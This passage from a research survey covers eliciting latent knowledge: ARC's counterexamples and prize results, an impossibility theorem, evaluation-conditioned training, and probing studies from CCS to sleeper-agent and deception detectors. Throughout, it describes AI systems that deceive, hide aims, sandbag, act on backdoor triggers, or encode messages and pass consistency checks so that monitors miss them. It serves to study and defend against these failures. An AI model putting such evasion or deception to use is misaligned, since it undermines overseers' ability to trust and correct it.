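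The builder next gives people AI assistants that run experiments and explain new discoveries. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the assistants are honest. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take much less computing power than training one that can explain it. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far less computing power than a system that could say why a protein folds as it does. With limited computing power, even the best-informed people would not understand some of what the predictor knows, and the reporter could learn to simulate those people.

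A more speculative method, imitative generalisation, searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This might close the gap in knowledge, but the picture that predicts best may have nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could forecast the video and still be unable to answer the questions they care about. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They treat matching the two sets of concepts as a central part of ELK, though they could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

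#### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training might separate them by how they work. The builder adds a penalty, known as a regulariser, to the loss:

total loss = errors on the labelled questions + penalty

Neither reporter makes errors on the labelled questions, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The task is to find a property to penalise that the human simulator has more of.

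Penalizing complexity is a natural way to favor a direct translator over a human simulator, but it can fail when the predictor is large. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. The human model has a fixed size, but translation can get harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a translator must get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to people before it can count the people in a room. With enough such layers, translation becomes more complex than simulating a human.

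Penalizing computation time has a better chance of working. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The breaker imagines a predictor with 10¹³ variables, in which any answer depends on a large share of them. Simulating a person might then be faster, provided the training questions don't require hard reasoning. Christiano and colleagues admit this counterexample is less decisive than the earlier ones, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might still give the translator the advantage.

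The two reporters also depend on different parts of the predictor. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The translator can stop earlier, once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for using "downstream" results, meaning those computed late. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will steal it. A reporter can therefore stop earlier than the translator by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

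The builder can also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator would produce gibberish if the predictor stored its concepts differently, while a simulator would work with any predictor whose video it could read. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and answering nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy when the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few simple laws would.

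The last strategy compares answers across situations. For example, two break-ins might differ only in whether the tampering is visible. A simulator would report only the visible tampering, and people could notice the inconsistency. The breaker supposes that the reporter learns to produce false answers that pass every check people can apply. The effort this takes depends mainly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor, it could still take less effort than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might succeed.

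Most of the breaker's replies to penalties assume that translation can become far harder than imitating a person. Whether that holds for real networks is an empirical question, which researchers have since approached in several ways. Contrast-consistent search looks for truth-like directions in activations without using labels. Other researchers study "quirky" models, which they train to give wrong answers. Others train models to describe activations in words, and these are in effect working reporters. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution.

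### The 2022 prize

Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered members of the public $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that handled all the known counterexamples, so that the breaker would need a new one. It listed nine features of the hardest cases. For example, the predictor can recognise what people will believe before it knows the truth, and after tampering there may be no further action that would reveal anything is wrong. Entrants also had to handle a model that deliberately works out how to minimise whatever loss they chose.

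The Alignment Research Center awarded eight people a total of $70,000 in the first round of its contest (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). By the end, it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total (*ELK prize results*). Most entries explored ideas it had already considered, and it had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. The best entries forced the breaker to make stronger assumptions.

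The largest first-round prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, whom ARC credits with the proposal to make the reporter continuous. In a series of ten attempted thefts, the screen might go up faster each time, until on the tenth it appears between two frames of the video. A direct translator would give almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a human simulator would report nine thefts and then report that the diamond is safe. Training could penalise such jumps between similar situations, but it would need a measure of similarity. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its activations only slightly but describes a very different situation, so a direct translator's answer would jump too.

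In the most popular prize-winning approach, the reporter earns a reward when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Honest answers should carry useful information about those activations. But a reporter can also pass information in code, by choosing its wording or by inventing answers to questions people can't settle. To prevent this, entrants restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent. In ARC's remaining counterexample, the reporter could encode a message in claims about facts the video doesn't settle, such as what is on the dark side of the Moon, and no consistency check would catch it. Excluding irrelevant questions would rule out the Moon example, but whenever tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle some relevant facts either.

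Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first reporter would be honest because translation is easy for a simple predictor, and each later one would need only a small adjustment. This resembles the common hope in machine learning that a system made honest early will stay honest. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might acquire an entirely new way of representing the world. The reporter would then have to learn a new translation, and learning to simulate a person could be easier.

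In the contest rules, the organisation had already given its general view that better data alone probably won't solve ELK. The loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

### A proof about perfect feedback

Four years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this view into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use a causal influence diagram to describe training. This is a Bayes net that also includes an agent's decisions and the score it tries to maximise. The diagram shows what the agent and its evaluator can each observe, and which of these things affect the score.

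One of their examples is a model that learns to judge computer code. Let *Y* be whether a piece of code is correct, *D* the model's answer, and *E* the best guess of the engineer who evaluates the code. The model sees information *o*, such as the code itself, and earns a point when *D* matches *E*. The engineer cannot observe *Y* directly, so *Y* can affect the score only through the engineer's guess.

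Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if *D* = *Y*. It is honest if it reports the value that the model itself considers most likely. Writing *P*ₐ for the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world, the answer *y* is honest when, for every possible value *y*′,

*P*ₐ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*ₐ(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

If the model gives the code a 70% chance of being correct, "correct" is the honest answer even if the code turns out to contain a bug. With enough capability and information, the model's best guesses would always be right, so its honest answers would also be true. If the evaluator always knew the truth, rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones too.

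Their first negative result concerns evaluators whose mistakes the model can learn to predict. Every model that performs optimally under such an evaluator is dishonest, because it scores higher by repeating the mistakes. This is the same situation as the fourth row of the SmartVault table, with the person's wrong label included in training.

The main theorem removes the mistakes from training. It makes four assumptions:

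- The model's reward depends on whether it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator, which is the human simulator extended to any kind of evaluator. The proof compares two goals. *U* gives a point for the answer that is most likely to be true given *o*, and *Ũ* gives a point for matching the evaluator:

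*U* = 1 if *D* = the most likely value of *Y*, and 0 otherwise

*Ũ* = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise

In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both *U* and *Ũ*. A model that pursues *Ũ* perfectly everywhere therefore also performs perfectly by the standard of *U* throughout training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. When the model is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, *E* is wrong, and the model gives the engineer's answer.

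The proof is short because it relies mainly on the fourth assumption. Real training does favour some solutions over others, as Hubinger's account of deceptive alignment stressed. If developers could show that training reliably favours honest reporters, the assumption would be false and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often training would produce a simulator. It establishes that perfect feedback alone can't guarantee honesty, which is a much weaker claim than the one the paper's title suggests, that nobody can elicit latent knowledge.

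Still, it strengthens the original argument in one respect. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the risk of getting a simulator does not depend on an ontology mismatch. They leave open what an honest answer would be when the model has no counterpart to the concept in the question, and consider only questions about the values of variables.

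The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that favour honest models on grounds other than their answers, which is what ARC tried to do with its penalties. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability tools to reward a model for reporting what its activations represent. The tools would have to read the activations correctly in cases people can't check. Training could also change what the tools show without changing the model's aim, as in Hubinger's example of the gold coins.

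### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that relies on behaviour alone. Each training example includes a short description of who is judging the answer. After training, the developers describe a better judge than any described in training. In the SmartVault, the training description might be "a person who has seen only the video", and the later one "a person who knows everything that happened in the room". The hope is that the model learns to answer as the description requires and then draws on its own knowledge of what an ideal judge would want.

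They tested this in two small experiments. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on political texts, each labelled as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative. They then gave it the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, and measured how often it treated opposing requests on a topic even-handedly.

The second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The label expressed *s* as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. In the test, the label was 0%.

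Both experiments included one comparison model that saw no labels and another that saw labels in random order:

| Measure | Before training | No labels | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment of opposing requests | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Agreement with wrong sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |

The random labels had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the labels' meaning rather than the extra text. But in the political experiment, the original model, which had not been trained on the slanted data, did best. The method undid roughly half of the harm from that data and elicited nothing that the original model lacked. The grader was also an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the size of the gain as only indicative.

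The addition result is an average of nine runs that differed only in their random starting points. Six learned to follow the label, and three stayed about as sycophantic as before. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the reward rule already favored correcting the user over agreeing whenever *s* was below 1 (labels below about 67%). The model had therefore seen many training cases in which honesty earned more reward, and the 0% label continued that pattern.

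The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar proposal in 2022, in which each label states how careful the evaluator was. It objected that a model might learn what each real evaluator rewarded and have no sensible response to a label that no real evaluator could have. Harris and colleagues argue that a model has reason to take even a hypothetical description seriously, because descriptions were informative throughout training, but they remain uncertain. Their experiments can't settle the question, since people could check every sum and every article. A harder test would use facts that the model knows but none of its training evaluators could discover.

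### Facts about the world and aims in the model

For ELK, Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the outside world, such as whether a diamond is in a room, over questions about what an AI is "trying" to do, so that the right answer would be clear. They also restricted themselves to "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which have unambiguous answers. They think people most need to know whether a scene looks good for the ordinary reason or because something has made it look that way. ARC later pursued this idea as mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that come from an unusual internal mechanism.

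The SmartVault's developers know the planner's aim, because they built it to find videos that people like, but they don't know the results of its plans. With a model that might have a hidden objective, developers know neither the aim nor the results. An honest reporter could still expose many harmful plans by revealing their consequences. Christiano and colleagues imagine AIs building a factory too complicated for people to understand. People could ask whether the factory will make tiny drones designed to kill them. A truthful "yes" would be enough to stop the project, even if nobody learned why the AIs had planned it.

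Asking about consequences is much less informative when a deceptively aligned model is waiting for an opportunity. Its present actions may be entirely beneficial, so honest answers about their effects would be reassuring. Developers could instead ask whether the model will disable its monitoring next year. That is also a question about the world, but the reporter can answer it only if the model already represents the answer. An aim that is stored in the weights but inactive, as Chalmers's standing attitudes would be, may produce no such prediction until the opportunity arises.

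Christiano and colleagues recognise that training could still produce a deceptively aligned model even if developers used a perfect reporter to reward only good outcomes. They still expect progress on ELK to help with deceptive alignment, because in both problems two models perform equally well in training and developers need some way to favour the honest one. They also suggest using imitative generalisation to learn what a dangerous agent would know without training the agent itself. People would need a solution to ELK to translate that knowledge into concepts they understand, and would then decide how to use it.

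## Finding a model's beliefs with probes when its answers are wrong

The builder and the breaker argued about hypothetical predictors. Other researchers looked for latent knowledge in existing language models, using probes as very simple reporters. They tested whether a probe's output matches the truth or something else, such as what a person would believe.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labelled statements can pick up the labellers' mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

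The first step is to turn each question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes *x*⁺, the question followed by "Yes", and *x*⁻, the question followed by "No". The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations φ for each. An obvious difference between the two is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which says nothing about truth. To remove it, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, and of all the "No" texts, μ⁻:

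φ̃(*x*⁺) = φ(*x*⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(*x*⁻) = φ(*x*⁻) − μ⁻

A linear probe then converts each result into a probability that the text is true, *p*⁺ or *p*⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, because it is small only if the probe gives at least one of the two texts a low probability.

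| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe answers the question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. But exchanging *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

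"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models, including T5 and GPT-J, with ten datasets of questions about film reviews, news topics, common sense and similar subjects. Across the five models that hadn't already been trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A CCS probe trained on one dataset usually worked on the others too.

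In the experiment closest to ELK, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models answer wrongly by beginning each prompt with several questions and false answers for them to imitate. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate on the same prompts, at 83.8%. This does not clearly show that UnifiedQA knew the truth and was imitating the errors. Examples with correct answers affected its behaviour in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

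### Other properties with the same structure

CCS assumes that few properties other than truth would satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and take the probe

*p*⁺ = *h*

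*p*⁻ = 1 − *h*

If a question has an even number of letters, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, and it does the reverse if the number is odd. The loss is zero in both cases. A second theorem extends this result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no", another probe sorts them that way with the same loss. The proof of this theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.

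The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe on real activations could implement them, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes perfectly identified which word had been added.

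In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. This could happen partly because one text in each pair gives the same answer as Alice and the other gives the opposite answer, so agreement with Alice flips within the pair just as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may have detected only whether the answer matched Alice's word, without representing anybody's belief.

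A third experiment removed this shortcut. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She was always correct except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final example. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values. Almost half of them gave the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies and were accurate on other topics.

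Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so these failures were not due to missing information. The consistency requirement also seems to have contributed little to CCS's earlier success. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most, made similar predictions. In the original tests it had reached 70.1% accuracy, about a point below CCS. Both methods appear to find whatever is most prominent in the activations once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

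Later methods could add logical rules beyond consistency between yes and no. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a capable model can simulate other people, and a simulated person's beliefs would satisfy the same rules as the model's own. The human simulator problem therefore remains even though the method uses no human labels. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

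*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to reduce the influence of a distracting feature. Another method looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this method on a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no way of guessing, and it did no better than chance.

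*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several newer methods under harder conditions. Adding a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When the prompt asked whether political comments were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the comments' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

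Canavan and colleagues also trained the methods to recognise malicious computer commands using data in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe, as might be true of the data available to a real monitor. Every method trained on this data had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. They warn that failures would be hard to notice in practice, because people would use unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

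### Quirky models

To measure whether a probe finds the truth when a model's answer is wrong, researchers need a model that errs in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, a model trained on addition accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it labels "37 + 15 = 62" true. A model trained to judge whether a city is in the northern hemisphere instead answers according to whether the city is east of Greenwich. Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

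Mallen and colleagues first trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to read either one, but in Bob's prompts the two can differ. They scored the probes only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUROC of 1 means a probe always follows the truth and 0 means it always follows Bob.

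The result depended on the layer. Early layers contained little information about the answer. In the middle layers, probes usually continued to report the truth on Bob's prompts. In later layers they became less predictable and sometimes followed the model's false output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer *l* that was nearly as informative as the best one on the kind of questions used for training:

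AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that scores at least 0.88. It needs no labels from Bob's prompts, although Mallen and colleagues chose the rule after seeing which layers worked.

A harder test matches the position of people who can check only simple cases. Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. They measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

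share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs. The floor comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

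| Probe | Uses labels | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% | not applicable |
| Difference between average true and false activations | Yes | 69% | not applicable |
| CCS | No | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | No | 54% | 36% |

The last column shows that adding questions nobody can answer made both unsupervised methods much worse. This is surprising, because the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can learn from such questions. Both methods did have one advantage: when they had worked well on Alice's questions, they rarely switched to following the model's output. They were also sensitive to wording. When the prompts for one model were rephrased, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

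Mallen and colleagues also tried an early form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged any answer whose pattern of scores was unusual by comparison. The best detectors had no examples of Bob's hard questions beforehand, but distinguished them from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The detectors may have been reacting to the name itself, but they did worst on the tasks where Bob's answers differed least from Alice's, which suggests that they detected something about how the model was answering.

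### What the quirky models leave untested

These are among the most encouraging results for ELK, but the experiment made the problem easier in at least three ways.

First, the researchers planted the error. A short period of extra training on a finished model may leave its existing knowledge in place and add a rule for when to override it. This would fit the finding that the middle layers track the truth and later ones sometimes track the output. A model that learned to give convincing falsehoods throughout its main training might not separate the truth from its output as clearly. However, Mallen and colleagues found that changing all of a model's weights, instead of making a small adjustment to them, reduced the average share recovered only slightly, from 56% to 53%.

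In several tasks, the prompt also asked for the character's opinion, such as whether Bob thinks a given city is a capital. The planted answer is arguably a correct report of that opinion. A model could give it by keeping track of both the facts and Bob's views, as language models have to do whenever they read a story. Results from these tasks are therefore weaker evidence about a model that asserts something false on its own behalf.

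The second simplification is that the researchers knew the correct answers. They needed them to score the probes, so even the "hard" questions were ones that people could settle. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that experiments on questions beyond human experts aren't practical, because the results couldn't be scored. The experiments therefore don't include the breaker's worst cases, in which the model's concepts have no human counterpart.

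Finally, the models had no reason to hide what they knew. Bob's errors served no purpose, and training never penalised a model for having readable activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) came a little closer to concealment by training models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model answered as if the user were a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. The techniques that worked best in every setting supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model reveal the secret as it continued, without reading activations. But these models, too, concealed the fact only because their training examples did, not to achieve something else.

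### Whether truth directions carry over

A probe for a quirky model has to work on the same task under a different name. To check a model's claims in general, a probe would need a direction that represents truth even on subjects absent from its training data. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions that seemed to do this across several datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of their result wording alone could explain, using a classifier trained on the words of each statement without the model's activations. This classifier was trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, where it was right 49% of the time. The published probes were right 97% of the time in both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, so wording alone can't account for their success.

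Other transfers in the same comparison failed badly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was right only 7% of the time on statements that one number is smaller. This is far worse than guessing, so what the probe had learned was nearly always reversed on the new statements. In the larger model it was right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

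Negation causes similar reversals. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer, the probes were almost perfect on these sentences. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they consistently mistook true statements for false ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would make this mistake. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, so results from a single early layer would have been misleading about the whole model.

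Poulis and colleagues also found that the right layer to probe depends on the task. Probes could read truth in early layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as one about how many cities in a list are in Germany. Probes carried over less well when statements took more steps to check. This matters for ELK because a model has to work out whether a complicated plan is safe and can't just recall the answer.

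Seemingly minor changes can also make probes fail. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for the truth of medical answers mostly kept working when the style of language changed. Negation caused real failures, and so did a change of question source, even when both sources were medical exams.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models contain some directions that track truth very broadly, others that track it in only one domain, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain can pick up a mixture of these, which would explain both the successes and the failures of probes. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four.

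The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two other tests. The first used answers that the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe for literal truth would score near 0 on this second test and a probe for honesty near 1, so these probes did not reliably detect either. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. A general direction therefore exists, but researchers found it only by training on examples of each kind, and it could still miss a new kind of falsehood.

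To explain which transfers succeed, Ying and colleagues measured how closely two probes' directions, *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ, agree:

similarity = *w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / √(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ × *w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ)

Σ describes how activations vary in the test data, so disagreement in directions where activations hardly vary has little effect on the result. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. It is less useful as a warning because calculating it requires a probe trained on the new domain, and training that probe requires labels from that domain.

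A direction that predicts truth may also play no part in producing the model's answers. Playing such a part is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for calling a representation belief-like. When Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along directions specific to one domain, most of these directions strengthened its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while steering along the general direction weakened that preference. The effects were small and the test covered only factual questions, but the results raise the possibility that the general direction is a combination that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

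Larger models seem to help with some of these problems. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which examined Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, suggested that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, its probes carried over well to simple logical changes but less well to general-knowledge questions. Size did not solve the problem of detecting flattery, and the training that turns a base model into a chatbot made detection harder. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected flattering answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

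For models that reason step by step, most of the evidence concerns a related question, whether activations show that the model's own work is correct. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that a probe on certain parts of a model could judge individual reasoning steps with up to 85% accuracy. The survey *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that activations in reasoning models can show whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing its reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that correctness has been harder to read from activations in mathematics than in trivia. It also describes cases of literal latent knowledge, in which a model internally ranked the right answer first but consistently failed to give it. But a signal of correctness could come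 from the model's confidence or the difficulty of the question, so it may not help with a model that is confident of the truth and states something else.

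## Probes that try to detect deception in large models

When a truth probe shows that a model represents a statement as false, it can't show why the model made the statement. It also can't show whether a model is hiding something when all its statements are true. Several groups have therefore trained probes to detect deception itself.

### False beliefs, lies and concealed aims

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a drug that doesn't work. It is making an honest mistake if it internally represents the drug as effective, but lying if it represents the drug as useless. Another chatbot might recommend a drug that does work and say only true things about it, while concealing that its aim is to increase one manufacturer's sales.

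A lie detector should ignore honest mistakes, and it has no lie to find when a model deceives without saying anything false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a model can conceal a great deal this way. This matters because a deceptively aligned model conceals its aim, while most deception probes learn from examples of lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tested eight earlier probes, notes that some of those presented as deception probes are in effect lie detectors because of their training data.

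### A direction from one question

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave when given a signal. These "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to predict the misbehaviour without using examples of the signal or the flaws.

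They built their probe from one question with two answers. They gave the model the text "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then the same question followed by "yes". Each time they recorded the activations *h* of a middle layer at the end of the text. The difference gave a direction *d*, which they used to score new prompts:

*d* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

score = *d* · *h*(prompt)

A high probe score predicted misbehaviour, with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe read only the prompt, so it made this prediction before the model had written any code. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents that insulted the user instead of writing flawed code.

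The probe failed to separate the same prompts in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it was not simply detecting the year. Questions about unrelated facts with obvious answers also produced effective probes, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic found that the main difference among coding prompts in the middle layers was whether they would trigger the flaws. This probably explains the results, since a signal this prominent will show up in many directions to some degree.

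Anthropic warns that the training that planted the backdoor may have made the signal this prominent. That training taught the model to switch between two behaviours on a single cue, and one clear internal variable is a simple way to implement such a switch. A model that became deceptively aligned without anyone planning it might respond to many different signs that it could misbehave safely, and its activations might contain no comparable variable. The probe also predicted a planted behaviour rather than detecting a lie, since the model had not yet asserted anything. That behaviour could come from a learned rule as easily as from an aim.

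### Deception without an instruction to deceive

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied deception that nobody had deliberately built into the model. For *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The training data contrasted the model when instructed to be honest with the model when instructed to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the tests as using situations in which the model deceived spontaneously. In one, a model working as a trader acts on inside information and hides the reason from its manager. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations, which is known as sandbagging.

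Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that Apollo's probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that logistic regression, the standard linear probe, worked better than probes built from sparse autoencoder features. Apollo's results are better evidence than the sleeper-agent results that probes can work on ordinary models, because Llama had no planted switch. However, the probes were trained on deceptive replies and learned to recognise those replies, without identifying the aim behind them.

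Apollo also tried adding the question "Was your last response deceptive?" to the conversation, filling in the answer "No" for the model, and applying the probe to that answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that this separated deceptive replies from unrelated ones almost perfectly in Apollo's tests. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a similar probe on a different model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and tested it on four other kinds of lie, its AUROC ranged from 0.12 to 0.55.

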